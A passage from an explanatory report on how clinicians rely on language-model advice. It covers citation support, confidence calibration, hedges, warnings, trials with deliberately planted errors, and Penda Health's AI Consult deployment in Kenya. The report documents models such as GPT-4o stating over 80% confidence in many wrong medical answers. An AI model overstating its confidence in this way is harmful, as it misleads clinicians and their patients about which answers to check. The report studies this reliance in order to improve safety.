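| RAIR (CORA right, physician wrong at first) | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| RSR (CORA wrong, physician right at first) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

When physicians thought a citation supported CORA's answer, they gave up their own 77% of the time if CORA was right and 65% of the time if it was wrong. When they thought no citation supported it, they rarely gave up a correct answer, but they also rejected two-thirds of CORA's valid corrections.

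Physicians had good reason to trust the supported answers, despite the alarming RSR of 34.8%. In those cases they corrected 93 errors and gave up 15 right answers, or about six corrections for each right answer lost. Supported answers were also right more often. Three physicians rated the citations for each of 192 questions, and CORA was right on 92.9% of the questions where most raters found support, compared with 65.8% of the others. Physicians may have been too sceptical of unsupported answers, since they missed 33 right corrections and avoided only 23 wrong ones.

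### Whether the citations caused the difference

According to the paper's abstract, citations "created an important asymmetry" between the two kinds of reliance. The study can't establish this, because the researchers didn't assign supportive citations at random. Instead, physicians rated how well the passages supported CORA's answer, after committing to their own answer and seeing CORA's. Those who doubted their first answer may have found CORA's convincing and then read the passage generously, while those who were sure of theirs may have read it strictly. The researchers tried to prevent this by reminding physicians above every rating to judge the support regardless of whether they believed the answer, but the two judgments are hard to separate.

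For example, suppose that physicians were unsure of their answer in 20 of the 48 decisions where CORA was wrong and they were right at first, and sure in the other 28. Suppose also that unsure physicians give up their answer 80% of the time and sure ones 4% of the time, whatever they think of the citations, and that unsure physicians see the citations as supportive in 18 of their 20 cases and sure ones in 5 of their 28. The RSR would then be about 37% with a supportive citation and 90% without one, very close to the real figures, even though the citations had no effect. The example assumes a very strong link between doubt and seeing citations as supportive, so the citations probably did influence some decisions, but their effect could be much smaller than the table suggests.

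The study also had no group that saw CORA's answers without citations, so there is no figure to compare the 64.6% with. Citations might have lowered the physicians' overall RSR by making some wrong answers look well founded, or raised it by showing that others had no basis. The design cannot separate CORA's influence from physicians changing their minds on their own. According to the published counts, physicians gave up a right answer in 23 cases, and in six of those CORA had agreed with their initial answer.

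The RSR figures come from only 48 decisions, 23 of them with a supportive citation. The gap of 57 percentage points is too large to be due to chance, but a rough 95% confidence interval runs from 35 to 79 points. This interval is probably too narrow, because many questions went to three physicians, so one misleading answer could be counted several times.

Physicians might also use citations differently at work. The study made them assess every passage, highlighted the relevant sentences and hid the names of the sources. A doctor in a clinic may see a respected guideline's name and not read the passage, which could make a bad citation more persuasive. The study also excluded questions for which CORA had not found enough evidence, so CORA's citations may be less helpful on the questions doctors actually ask.

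### An experiment that would settle it

Chanda and colleagues propose varying the answer's correctness and the citation's quality separately. Right and wrong answers would each appear with a passage that supports the answer, one merely on the same topic, one that contradicts the answer, or no citation. If each physician saw a randomly chosen version, her doubts about her first answer could not explain a difference between the versions. The most important comparison would be between the RSR for wrong answers with a passage merely on the same topic and the RSR for the same answers with no citation.

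To pair a wrong answer with a citation that supports it, the researchers would have to use something like an outdated guideline, because an accurate source cannot truly support a wrong answer. It would also help to ask only half of the physicians to rate the citations, since rating a passage forces them to read it.

Such an experiment is feasible. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in RSR from 65% to 45%, it would need, for each version, roughly 95 decisions in which the physician was right at first and the advice was wrong. If half the answers were wrong and physicians were as accurate alone as in the first study, each physician's 16 questions would produce five or six such decisions. Four versions would then require nearly 70 physicians, or somewhat more because decisions by the same physician tend to be similar. However, physicians might become suspicious of a system that is wrong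 half the time and resist its errors more than they would at work.

### Sources assigned at random

The closest existing experiment used laypeople. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, asked 308 American adults difficult factual questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. Each question came with an answer from a fictional language model. The researchers varied whether the answer was right, whether it included an explanation, and whether it included three links to sources. The table shows how often participants agreed with the model.

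| | Answer only | With links | With explanation | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model right | 67.2% | 73.4% | 78.2% | 79.9% |
| Model wrong | 78.2% | 68.2% | 82.8% | 76.9% |

Explanations made participants agree more often with both right and wrong answers. Citation links made them agree more often with right answers and less often with wrong ones, as a hospital would want. Participants still accepted most of the wrong answers, partly because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong.

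The sources were different, which may be why this result looks like the opposite of the worry about physicians. Here the links led to real, mostly accurate pages, so a page beside a wrong answer would often contradict it. Forty-five participants wrote that they had departed from the model's answer when it conflicted with the sources. CORA's passages were those the model had relied on to reach its wrong answer, so they were more likely to seem to agree with it. A citation can expose an error only if the reader checks the source and it contradicts the answer or plainly fails to support it.

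In the same experiment, 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link. When the model was wrong and offered links, participants were right 37.0% of the time if they opened one and 24.2% if they did not. Those who opened links may already have been more careful, so the links may not account for the whole difference. A fluent answer may discourage checking. Warren (2026) found in *Show me the evidence* that non-experts judging factual claims consulted the underlying evidence less often when they also had a written explanation, although they returned to it when the explanation seemed flawed.

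### What makes stated confidence useful

A model can also warn the reader about a particular answer by giving a percentage confidence or writing "I'm not sure". This helps only if answers stated with more confidence are right more often.

A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often its answers are right. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, giving 60 of the answers 90% confidence and the other 40 answers 60% confidence. If 54 of the first group and 24 of the second are right, the model is perfectly calibrated. If it had given all 100 answers 90% confidence, it would have been overconfident by 12 percentage points, because only 78 were right.

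The usual summary is the expected calibration error. Researchers sort the answers into bands by stated confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each band, and average the gaps:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{b}\frac{n_b}{N}\,\left|\text{accuracy}_b-\text{confidence}_b\right|$$

Here *n*<sub>b</sub> is the number of answers in band *b* and *N* is the total. The error is 0 for the calibrated model and 0.12 for the overconfident one.

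However, a well-calibrated model helps a clinician decide which answers to check only if its confidence is lower for wrong answers than for right ones. A model that claimed 78% confidence in all 100 answers would also have a calibration error of 0, but the clinician would learn nothing about which ones to check.

The same is true of a hedge in words. Take the clinician in the earlier example, who could correct 20 wrong answers by following the software but could also abandon 10 right ones. Suppose that a hedge makes her less likely to accept any piece of advice by the same amount, *d*. If hedges appear on a share *h*<sub>R</sub> of the right corrections and a share *h*<sub>W</sub> of the wrong ones, her final score changes by

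$$d\,(10\,h_W-20\,h_R)$$

If *d* is 0.3 and half of all the advice is hedged at random, she loses three corrections and avoids 1.5 mistakes, so she ends up worse off. If 80% of the wrong advice and 20% of the right advice is hedged, she loses 1.2 corrections and avoids 2.4 mistakes. In this example, hedging helps only if the share of wrong advice that is hedged is more than twice the share of right advice that is hedged, because there is twice as much right advice as wrong. This minimum ratio rises as the software becomes more accurate.

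### How well models' confidence tracks correctness

In *When Confidence Fails*, Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) gave five models 500 multiple-choice questions from Indian medical entrance examinations and asked for a confidence figure with each answer. The last column shows how often each model gave a wrong answer with high confidence (over 80%).

| Model | Accuracy | Average confidence | Calibration error | Wrong with high confidence |
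|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 82.8% | 80.9% | 0.040 | 3.4% |
| GPT-4o | 78.4% | 90.9% | 0.119 | 18.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 70.6% | 90.1% | 0.193 | 24.8% |
| LLaMA-3 (8B) | 75.0% | 90.8% | 0.171 | 22.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 49.8% | 98.7% | 0.489 | 49.8% |

GPT-5's stated confidence was close to its accuracy, while the other four models were overconfident. The difference was greatest among wrong answers, where GPT-5 stated high confidence in about a fifth of cases and GPT-4o in about five-sixths. A clinician who checked only the answers with confidence below 80% would have caught most of GPT-5's mistakes but few of GPT-4o's. The results show that a model's confidence can be informative, but they don't show how good current models are, because all five had successors by the time the study appeared.

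The paper also argues, on weaker evidence, that the models are insensitive to uncertainty. In one test, the researchers added a warning that clinical details might be missing, and the models' confidence hardly changed. But the questions stayed the same and accuracy hardly changed either, so a calibrated model should have stayed about as confident.

In another test, the researchers replaced the right option with "insufficient information to determine the correct answer". GPT-4o chose this option 38.2% of the time and GPT-5 only 19.2%. The models should have noticed that the remaining options were wrong, but the new option was not quite true either, because the case description still contained all the original information. GPT-5's average confidence fell to 69.1%, which would have given a reader some warning, but 18.6% of its answers were still wrong with high confidence. This matters because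 a doctor can easily ask a question that rests on a false assumption and has no right answer.

Exam questions are also more clear-cut than real cases, so a model that is calibrated on them might not be when the history is incomplete or the question is unusual.

### How people respond to hedges

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, tested hedges on 404 American crowd workers. Each participant answered eight yes-or-no medical questions and could use the internet. Most also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which were wrong for four of the eight questions. For one group, half of these answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". For another, half began with an impersonal hedge such as "It's not clear, but it seems". The researchers placed the hedges at random, so hedges were equally common on right and wrong answers.

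| Participants' accuracy | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 77.9% | 64.7% |
| AI without hedges | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| AI with first-person hedges | 90.2% | 47.8% |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 88.7% | 40.1% |

First-person hedges raised overall accuracy from 63.9% to 72.8%. The improvement with impersonal hedges was smaller and not statistically significant. Even with hedges, when the AI's answer was wrong, participants did much worse than people who had no AI.

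Random hedges helped, possibly because a hedge can prompt people to check an answer. The simple formula omits this effect and assumes that a hedge reduces acceptance of right and wrong advice equally. Within the same group, participants reported searching the internet for 34.1% of answers with a first-person hedge and 23.0% of those without one. Checking exposes wrong answers and confirms right ones, but a clinician with no time to check would lose this benefit.

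The other reason is that the AI was wrong half the time. Within the group that saw impersonal hedges, a hedge reduced accuracy by about 12 percentage points when the AI was right and increased it by about 15 when it was wrong, so random hedges improve accuracy overall only if the AI is right less than about 57% of the time. For first-person hedges, the limit is about 70%. CORA was right far more often than that. These limits are rough, because they come from an exploratory analysis, and the table suggests that hedges do little harm when the AI is right. Still, they are a good reason not to hedge every answer from an accurate model as a precaution.

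In the 2025 experiment on sources, three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, for instance by giving population figures that disproved the claim about Brazil. None of the explanations for right answers did. Participants agreed with 69.7% of the self-contradictory wrong answers and 83.3% of the consistent ones. The contradictions may have worked like a well-placed hedge, because a cue that appears only on wrong answers can reduce agreement with them without reducing agreement with right answers. But they arose by accident and on only three questions, so other features of those questions may explain the difference.

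A hedge also works only if readers notice it. In the experiment on tone described earlier, members of the public rated a chatbot's medical advice as confident even when its wording was tentative. Readers are probably less likely to miss a hedge in the first words of an answer.

### More detailed displays of uncertainty

An answer may mix claims of high and low confidence, so a single figure for the whole answer can hide the doubtful ones. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested whether more detail helps. Their 192 American participants all had degrees and experience with language models, but none had a medical job. They answered eight medical questions with help from a small model, GPT-4o-mini, and half of the model's answers were wrong. One group saw no indication of uncertainty. Each of the other groups saw either a single figure for the whole answer,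 a diagram with a figure for each step of the argument, or shading on uncertain words.

None of the displays made participants more accurate. Participants were right 65.7% of the time without uncertainty information and between 61.7% and 64.8% with it. Shading the words increased agreement with the model from 67.4% to 73.0%, and the increase was about six points whether the model was right or wrong. The diagram did not change agreement, but it reduced checking. Participants who saw it opened a link for 31.8% of questions, compared with 55.7% without uncertainty information, and searched the web less.

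Participants may have treated the diagram as a substitute for checking. In a clinic, the risk is that a detailed display could reassure a doctor that the software has already checked its own weak points. However, the estimates came from a model that is often overconfident, and the researchers deliberately did not select answers with good estimates. The displays also differed in both form and detail. Better estimates, or a plainer way of showing them, might have worked.

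People also disagree about what confidence means. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight chatbot users, who variously took a confidence percentage to mean the chance that the answer was right, the proportion of the answer that was right, or the proportion that came from the source. One person thought high confidence meant that the system had already double-checked the answer, so she wouldn't need to. In a further experiment with 5,151 people, confidence labels, percentages and sources slightly changed how accurate and trustworthy an answer seemed, but these effects disappeared once participants learned whether the answer was right. Participants were sceptical of medical answers whichever indicator they saw. The experiment measured impressions, so it gives little evidence about what people would do with a wrong answer.

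None of these experiments on hedges and displays of uncertainty recruited clinicians. A physician might use a hedge better than a layperson, because she can judge whether the doubt is reasonable and knows where to look for an answer. But she might ignore it if she sees the same phrase fifty times a day, as physicians do with frequent alerts. The earlier experiment with boxes on chest X-rays showed physicians confidence figures, but the advice did not come from a language model.

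### General warnings that AI makes mistakes

A general warning is simpler to provide than a confidence estimate because it does not require knowing which answers are doubtful. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) tested such warnings in three experiments, the first with 175 university students and the others with 198 and 243 people recruited through an online platform. Participants played clinicians diagnosing an invented disease by judging whether a picture of tissue contained more dark or light cells. An invented AI system labelled each of 60 pictures and always mislabelled one type, which made up ten of the 60.

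In the first experiment, one group read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, another read that 80% were correct, and a third read nothing about accuracy. In the other two experiments, some participants read a general warning that AI systems "are not infallible" and can be biased. The table compares errors on the pictures where the AI was wrong with errors on one type of picture where it was right. In that type, the proportions of dark and light cells were reversed (for example, 40% dark instead of 60%). The figures for the second experiment are averages of two subgroups.

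| | AI wrong: warned | AI wrong: not warned | AI right: warned | AI right: not warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 (told 20% wrong) | 13% | 29% | 7% | 5% |
| Experiment 2 (general warning) | 17% | 30% | 6% | 6% |
| Experiment 3 (general warning) | 32% | 35% | 5% | 3% |

Students who read that 80% of the recommendations were correct made errors on 20% of the pictures where the AI was wrong, a rate between those of the other two groups and not significantly different from either. Vicente and Matute recommend stating the error rate instead of the accuracy. This seems harmless, but the evidence that it works better is weak.

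The general warning significantly reduced errors in the second experiment but not in the third. The two experiments used the same warning and nearly the same task, and the difference between the effects could easily be due to chance. Combining the results gives a reduction of about nine percentage points, with a rough 95% confidence interval from 1 to 16. This is small compared with the harm that the wrong advice did, since people in the third experiment who worked without the AI made errors on only 4% of the pictures that the AI got wrong.

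Warnings showed little sign of making people reject correct advice, since errors on pictures where the AI was right rose by two points at most. But most of these pictures were so easy that participants would have been right even if they had ignored the AI. The best evidence comes from the reversed pictures in the third experiment, which were harder. People without the AI made errors on 13% of them, and correct advice reduced this to 3% without a warning and 5% with one. The warning might have raised errors by anywhere from zero to seven points. Rejecting correct advice would do much more harm when a physician faces a difficult diagnosis.

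Ignorance of the AI's flaws does not seem to have been the main reason students followed its wrong advice. In the first experiment, the students who received no information about accuracy later estimated that 22.3% of the recommendations had been wrong. Their estimate was closer to the true figure (16.7%) than that of either informed group, yet they followed the wrong advice most often. A general warning applies equally to right and wrong answers, so it can help only by making people look more carefully, and here the mistake was visible to anyone who looked. The medical students in the prescribing experiment had also received such a warning, and they still gave in to most of the false alarms.

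## What happened when clinicians used language models in trials and in clinics?

Researchers have studied clinicians using language models in experiments with planted errors and in clinics with real patients. The two kinds of study seem to have opposite results.

### Planted errors and trained physicians

Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues in Lahore tested whether physicians trained in using AI would still follow a language model's mistakes. For their trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, they recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the answers critically.

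Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult conventional reference sources and recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had put errors into the recommendations for three of the cases. According to the trial's registration, Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, the errors were subtle, but a trained doctor should have noticed them.

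Reviewers scored each physician's possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps, without knowing which advice the physician had received. Physicians offered flawed advice averaged 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for those offered unaltered advice.

The raw gap is 11.6 points, but the main result is an adjusted difference of 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7), which estimates the gap if the groups had been alike in other respects that affect scores, such as experience. The adjustment widened the gap by 2.4 points, which implies that the physicians with flawed advice were otherwise slightly more likely to score well. Chance can easily produce an imbalance of this size with only 22 people in each group.

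Both figures average over all six cases, although only three contained errors. If the errors had no effect on the other three, they lowered physicians' scores by about 23 points per flawed case by the raw figures and 28 by the adjusted ones. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants in both groups chose to consult ChatGPT, so scores probably fell further among those who read the flawed advice.

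These physicians still made errors after the training. It may have helped, but the trial cannot show whether it did because everyone received it. There was also no group without ChatGPT, so the gap between the groups combines the harm from wrong advice with the loss of the right advice that the other group received. Physicians working alone might have scored somewhere in between.

An earlier trial in Pakistan did compare a language model with conventional resources. Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) reports that physicians in that trial scored 71.4 on average with the model, about the same as Qazi's physicians scored with flawed advice. Scores evidently depend heavily on the cases and the marking, so the earlier trial cannot supply the comparison missing from Qazi's.

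### Sharing an error without deferring to it

A physician can give the same wrong answer as a computer without being influenced by it. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) measured how often this happens. Thirteen Spanish family physicians each held 20 spoken consultations with virtual patients played by a language model. The researchers chose difficult cases.

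In 140 consultations, selected at random, an AI assistant listened to the conversation and displayed likely diagnoses, brief reasons and further questions to ask. In the other 120, it produced diagnoses that the physician never saw. The table shows how often the physician's first diagnosis matched the assistant's. The second row is the totals minus the consultations in which the assistant was wrong.

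| | Physician saw the suggestion | Physician did not see it |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant wrong, physician gave the same wrong diagnosis | 29 of 51 (56.9%) | 19 of 47 (40.4%) |
| Assistant right, physician gave the same right diagnosis | 73 of 89 (82.0%) | 47 of 73 (64.4%) |

When the assistant was wrong, physicians who saw its suggestion made the same mistake 56.9% of the time, compared with 40.4% for physicians who could not see it. Misleading symptoms can lead a physician and a language model to the same wrong diagnosis, so a match does not always show deference. At the 40.4% rate, about 21 of the 51 diagnoses by physicians who saw the suggestion would have matched the error anyway, which leaves about eight of the 29 matches to attribute to seeing it. Even that excess is uncertain, because the adjusted difference was 17.0 percentage points with a confidence interval from −2.7 to 36.8.

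Physicians could also have influenced the assistant. Its only input was the conversation, so a physician who suspected acid reflux and asked mainly about meals may have made the case sound like reflux.

Seeing the assistant's suggestion increased physicians' agreement with it by about 17 points, whether it was right or wrong. Physicians seem to have leaned towards whatever the assistant displayed, with little sign that they could tell good suggestions from bad ones. The assistant still helped overall because it was right in almost two-thirds of consultations. Physicians could submit up to three diagnoses, and at least one was correct in 75% of consultations with the assistant and 65% without it (adjusted odds ratio 2.68, 1.24 to 6.12). Their first diagnosis was correct in 56.4% of consultations with the assistant and 50.8% without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

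The comparison probably makes the assistant look better than it is, because physicians working without it were not allowed to look anything up. Medsys AI, which makes the assistant, supplied the software and is among the authors' affiliations.

A small pilot study found that clinicians may accept advice they doubt. Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026), in *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, asked 59 nurses and nine physicians to accept or reject a language model's recommendations for 21 written cases. Eleven recommendations were wrong, and participants learned after each case whether the advice had been right. They accepted 374 of 748 wrong recommendations (50%) and rejected 112 of 680 right ones (16.5%).

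On average, participants rated their trust in wrong recommendations about three-quarters of a point lower than in correct ones on a seven-point scale, but they still accepted half of the wrong ones. They did not give their own diagnosis first, so some may have accepted wrong advice because their own judgment agreed with it. Judging a diagnosis is also not a typical task for many nurses.

### AI Consult

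Penda Health runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, with more than 1,000 patient visits a day. Most patients see a clinical officer instead of a doctor. Clinical officers have three years of training and a year's internship. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), written by staff of Penda and OpenAI, describes AI Consult, which sends a clinician's notes to a language model and displays its comments.

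In the first version, introduced in February 2024, clinicians pressed a button and chose which part of the visit they wanted feedback on. Penda's staff reviewed 100 cases, rated 85 of the answers four or five out of five, and considered none unsafe. But clinicians used the tool in only about 60% of visits and often ignored correct advice. Because the tool gave feedback only on request, it also couldn't help clinicians who didn't realise they had missed something.

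The second version, introduced in January 2025, runs in the background. It checks the record whenever the clinician types in an important field, such as the diagnosis or the medicines, and then leaves it. The model, GPT-4o, returns a colour, a reason for it and an action to consider. Green appears as a tick and means that the model found no problem. Yellow is a noninterruptive alert, a ringing bell that the clinician can open or ignore. Red is an interruptive alert, a pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing, but it is not a hard stop because she can leave her decision unchanged.

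Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes how a yellow alert helped Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer. She thought a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose had a cold, but the alert flagged his fast heart rate and recommended checking his heart. She heard a murmur and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. Njeri finds the tool's advice helpful about half the time and says the rest is seldom wrong. Advice that is correct but unhelpful does little direct harm, but clinicians who see too much of it could stop reading the alerts.

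### Deciding when to interrupt

Penda first planned to check the record only when the clinician sent the patient to another room, such as the pharmacy or the laboratory. In testing, this was too late, because the clinician had often already explained the next steps to the patient and it was awkward to take them back. Checking after each field gave clinicians the advice earlier, while the next steps were still easy to change.

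The new trigger caused a different problem. If a red alert about an earlier field appeared while a clinician was typing her notes, she had to leave the notes to acknowledge it, and the software treated this as a sign that she had finished them. It then sent the half-written notes to the model, which could produce another red alert about missing information. Acknowledging that alert could start the process again. Penda's engineers fixed this by making the software ignore acknowledgements when deciding whether to run another check.

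The team set the thresholds between colours mostly through the prompt, which defined each colour and gave examples of green, yellow and red cases. Missing vital signs, such as temperature and pulse, always had to produce a red alert because so many later decisions depend on them. At first the model also gave red alerts for gaps in the patient's history. These alerts were reasonable, but resolving them all would have required much longer notes than Penda's clinicians usually write, so the team made that threshold more lenient.

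The original design had only the red pop-up, and the other two colours were added later. Testing had revealed many moderate problems that were worth mentioning but not serious enough to interrupt the clinician. Without a green tick, clinicians also kept waiting to see whether an alert was coming. Speed mattered because of this waiting. When many clinicians began using the tool at once, answers slowed down, and Penda had to rebuild part of the software to get the average below three seconds.

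### Fewer errors in the notes

Korom and colleagues studied 39,849 visits to 15 clinics between January 30 and April 18, 2025, although their totals for the two groups add up to 39,579. Penda had randomly assigned half of the clinicians at each clinic to receive AI Consult. A panel of 108 physicians rated the notes from a sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool.

From March onwards, after a month to get used to AI Consult, clinicians who had it made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (95% confidence interval 7% to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (7% to 18%) than those who did not. The published figures imply that diagnostic errors occurred in about 29% of visits with AI Consult and 35% without it, and treatment errors in about 49% and 57%. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients whose clinician had AI Consult reported not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of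 the others, which was not a clear difference.

The physicians on the panel saw only the notes, which is a weakness because AI Consult encourages clinicians to write more. By the end of the study, the typical note was about 600 characters long with the tool and 490 without it, so some of the apparent improvement may be better record-keeping. The physicians also agreed only modestly about which visits contained errors (kappa between 0.22 and 0.29).

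In a study at two Nigerian clinics, *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery* (2026), health workers drafted a care plan and could revise it after feedback from a language model. Academic physicians who later read a sample of the notes preferred the assisted plans, but physicians who had examined and treated the same patients saw little or no improvement in the diagnoses or treatment decisions.

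### Getting clinicians to act on red alerts

Penda tracked the share of visits "left in red" to see whether clinicians acted on the tool's warnings. A visit was left in red if the last check of at least one part of the record was still red. The software also ran silently for clinicians without the tool, so Penda could compare the two groups. At first, 35% to 40% of visits were left in red in both groups, so clinicians who could see the alerts were hardly more likely to fix the problems than those who could not.

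Penda then began a campaign. Respected colleagues in each clinic explained how the tool had helped them, coaches contacted clinicians who rarely acted on its advice, and each clinician learned how her left-in-red rate compared with her peers'. This peer comparison resembles the monthly emails in the American antibiotic trial. By the end of the study, the left-in-red rate had fallen to 20% among clinicians with the tool and remained at 40% among the others.

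Clinicians with AI Consult also began to write notes that triggered fewer red alerts. The share of their visits with an initial red alert fell from 45% to 35%, while it stayed between 45% and 50% in the other group. At the end, about 35% of visits with the tool started with a red alert and 20% finished with one, which suggests that clinicians resolved somewhat less than half of the alerts. This estimate is rough because a problem can also first appear late in a visit.

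The effect on treatment errors rose from 4% in the first month to 13% after the campaign started. Korom and colleagues take this as evidence that active encouragement matters. They are probably right, but the difference falls just short of the usual threshold for significance (*z* about 1.8). Penda had also made the software faster and revised its prompts during the first month.

Rewarding clinicians for clearing red alerts is also risky, because it rewards them for agreeing with the software even when it is wrong. The panel's ratings give some indication of how reliable the colours were.

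| Colour at the last check | Visits with a diagnostic error | Visits with a treatment error |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 46.2% | 68.1% |
| Yellow | 35.3% | 54.0% |
| Green | 20.5% | 33.6% |

The colours were informative about diagnosis and treatment, but not about whether clinicians had ordered the right tests. Even so, the panel found no diagnostic error in more than half of the visits that ended in red for diagnosis, and it found treatment errors in a third of those that ended in green for treatment. A clinician who took the green tick to mean her plan was safe could make an omission error, as the medical students did when their prescribing software failed to flag a dangerous drug.

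During the first month, an infant with fever, vomiting and low blood oxygen died after AI Consult had produced several red alerts that recommended oxygen and another check of the child's breathing. Penda could not establish whether the clinician had seen them, because red alerts did not yet appear reliably. In the group without the tool, a young adult with chest pain died after a visit in which the software, running silently, had produced red alerts that the clinician was not shown. Penda's reviewers found no case in which the tool's advice had actively caused harm.

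OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, paid for this study, selected the physicians on the panel, and helped with the analysis and the report. Seven of the 18 authors worked at the company. The random assignment and blinded ratings limit how much OpenAI could have influenced the results, but a more independent trial was clearly desirable.

### The randomised trial

That trial began four days after the first study ended. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at Penda's 16 clinics to work with or without AI Consult. They enrolled 9,691 patients and telephoned them after 3 and 14 days. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned care at a higher level, and suffering harm from a missed diagnosis or a wrong prescription.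 Kenyan family physicians decided which cases counted as treatment failures, without knowing whether the clinician had used the tool.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose clinician had AI Consult and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose clinician did not. The unadjusted odds of failure were slightly higher with the tool (odds ratio about 1.08), but the adjusted estimate was lower with it (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08).

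Agweyu and colleagues do not discuss this reversal, but the uneven split of patients between the groups at each clinic probably explains much of it. They randomised clinicians rather than patients, so some clinics had far more patients in one group than in the other. The Zimmerman clinic had 1,088 patients with AI Consult and 401 without it, while the Pipeline clinic had 90 with it and 585 without. If treatment failed more often at Zimmerman in both groups, the AI group would look worse overall even if the tool helped.

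The table combines the real numbers of patients at these two clinics with invented failure rates. AI Consult cuts the failure rate by a quarter at each clinic, but the overall failure rate is higher with it.

| | Patients without AI Consult | Patients with AI Consult | Failures without | Failures with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zimmerman | 401 | 1,088 | 4.0% | 3.0% |
| Pipeline | 585 | 90 | 1.0% | 0.75% |
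| Both clinics | 986 | 1,178 | 2.2% | 2.8% |

The adjusted analysis avoids this problem by accounting for the clinic. It also accounts for the clinician, since a few busy officers with unusually ill patients could distort the raw totals in the same way. The adjusted figure is therefore the better guide. It suggests about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, but is compatible with a range from 13 fewer to one more. Michigan Public describes the result as a 23% decrease that was not statistically significant. Readers could easily mistake that percentage for a fall in the actual number of failures.

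The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit. One of them, Bilal Mateen, told Michigan Public that a conclusive trial would need about 139,000 people. Some clinicians in the comparison group had presumably used AI Consult in the earlier study until a few days before the trial. If they had learned from it, the trial may also have underestimated the benefit.

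As in the first study, the notes improved. Reviewers were more likely to consider the diagnosis appropriate (adjusted odds ratio 1.74, 1.28 to 2.36) and the treatment plan appropriate (1.71, 1.25 to 2.34). But the researchers found no clear difference in whether clinicians prescribed antibiotics correctly to patients with fever, or in how they treated high blood pressure or malnutrition. These results fit the suspicion that notes improve more than care, although some of the comparisons involved too few patients to rule out a benefit.

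OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical guidance for developing AI Consult but had no role in the trial's design, analysis or publication. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial, and PATH, a global health charity, sponsored it. Two of the researchers held stock options in Penda.

### Good advice that clinicians only partly followed

The trial's reviewers also examined 1,000 red alerts. They rated the advice definitely safe and appropriate in 494 cases and mostly so in 424, or 91.8% in total. They rated it at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate in 42 cases and were neutral about the other 40. They then judged whether the clinician's response was justified.

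| Clinician's response | Alerts | Justified | Not justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the advice fully | 195 | 180 (92%) | 15 (8%) |
| Followed it partly | 573 | 86 (15%) | 487 (85%) |
| Did not follow it | 232 | 18 (8%) | 214 (92%) |
| Total | 1,000 | 284 (28.4%) | 716 (71.6%) |

Clinicians completely ignored only 23.2% of these alerts, which is low compared with the override rates for most prescribing alerts. But reviewers found only 28.4% of the responses justified, and most of the responses they criticised came from clinicians who had followed part of the advice. A study that recorded only whether clinicians accepted or overrode each alert would have missed this, and could have counted the other 76.8% of alerts as successes.

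The 71.6% may overstate how often clinicians were wrong. Reviewers accepted almost every response that fully agreed with the model's advice and rejected almost everything else, so they may have used that advice as their standard. They had read it before judging the response, and they had not met the patient. A clinician might reasonably skip a test that the patient could not afford, or leave out one of four suggestions because it would make no difference. Still, even if half of the rejected responses were defensible, clinicians would have mishandled more than a third of these serious warnings.

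### Too much deference or too little

The physicians in Lahore seem to have deferred too much, and the clinical officers in Nairobi too little. Part of this contrast comes from how often the advice was wrong. Suppose a clinician follows a random 60% of the advice she receives. In an experiment with 100 recommendations, half of them wrong, she follows about 30 wrong ones and seems to defer too much. Among Penda's 1,000 red alerts, she ignores about 367 of the 918 good ones and follows about 25 of the 42 bad ones, so she seems to defer too little, although she behaves the same way in both settings.

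An experiment with many planted errors is well suited to detecting over-reliance, while a clinic where most of the advice is good is better for detecting under-reliance. The pilot in which most participants were nurses suggests that the same people can be prone to both.

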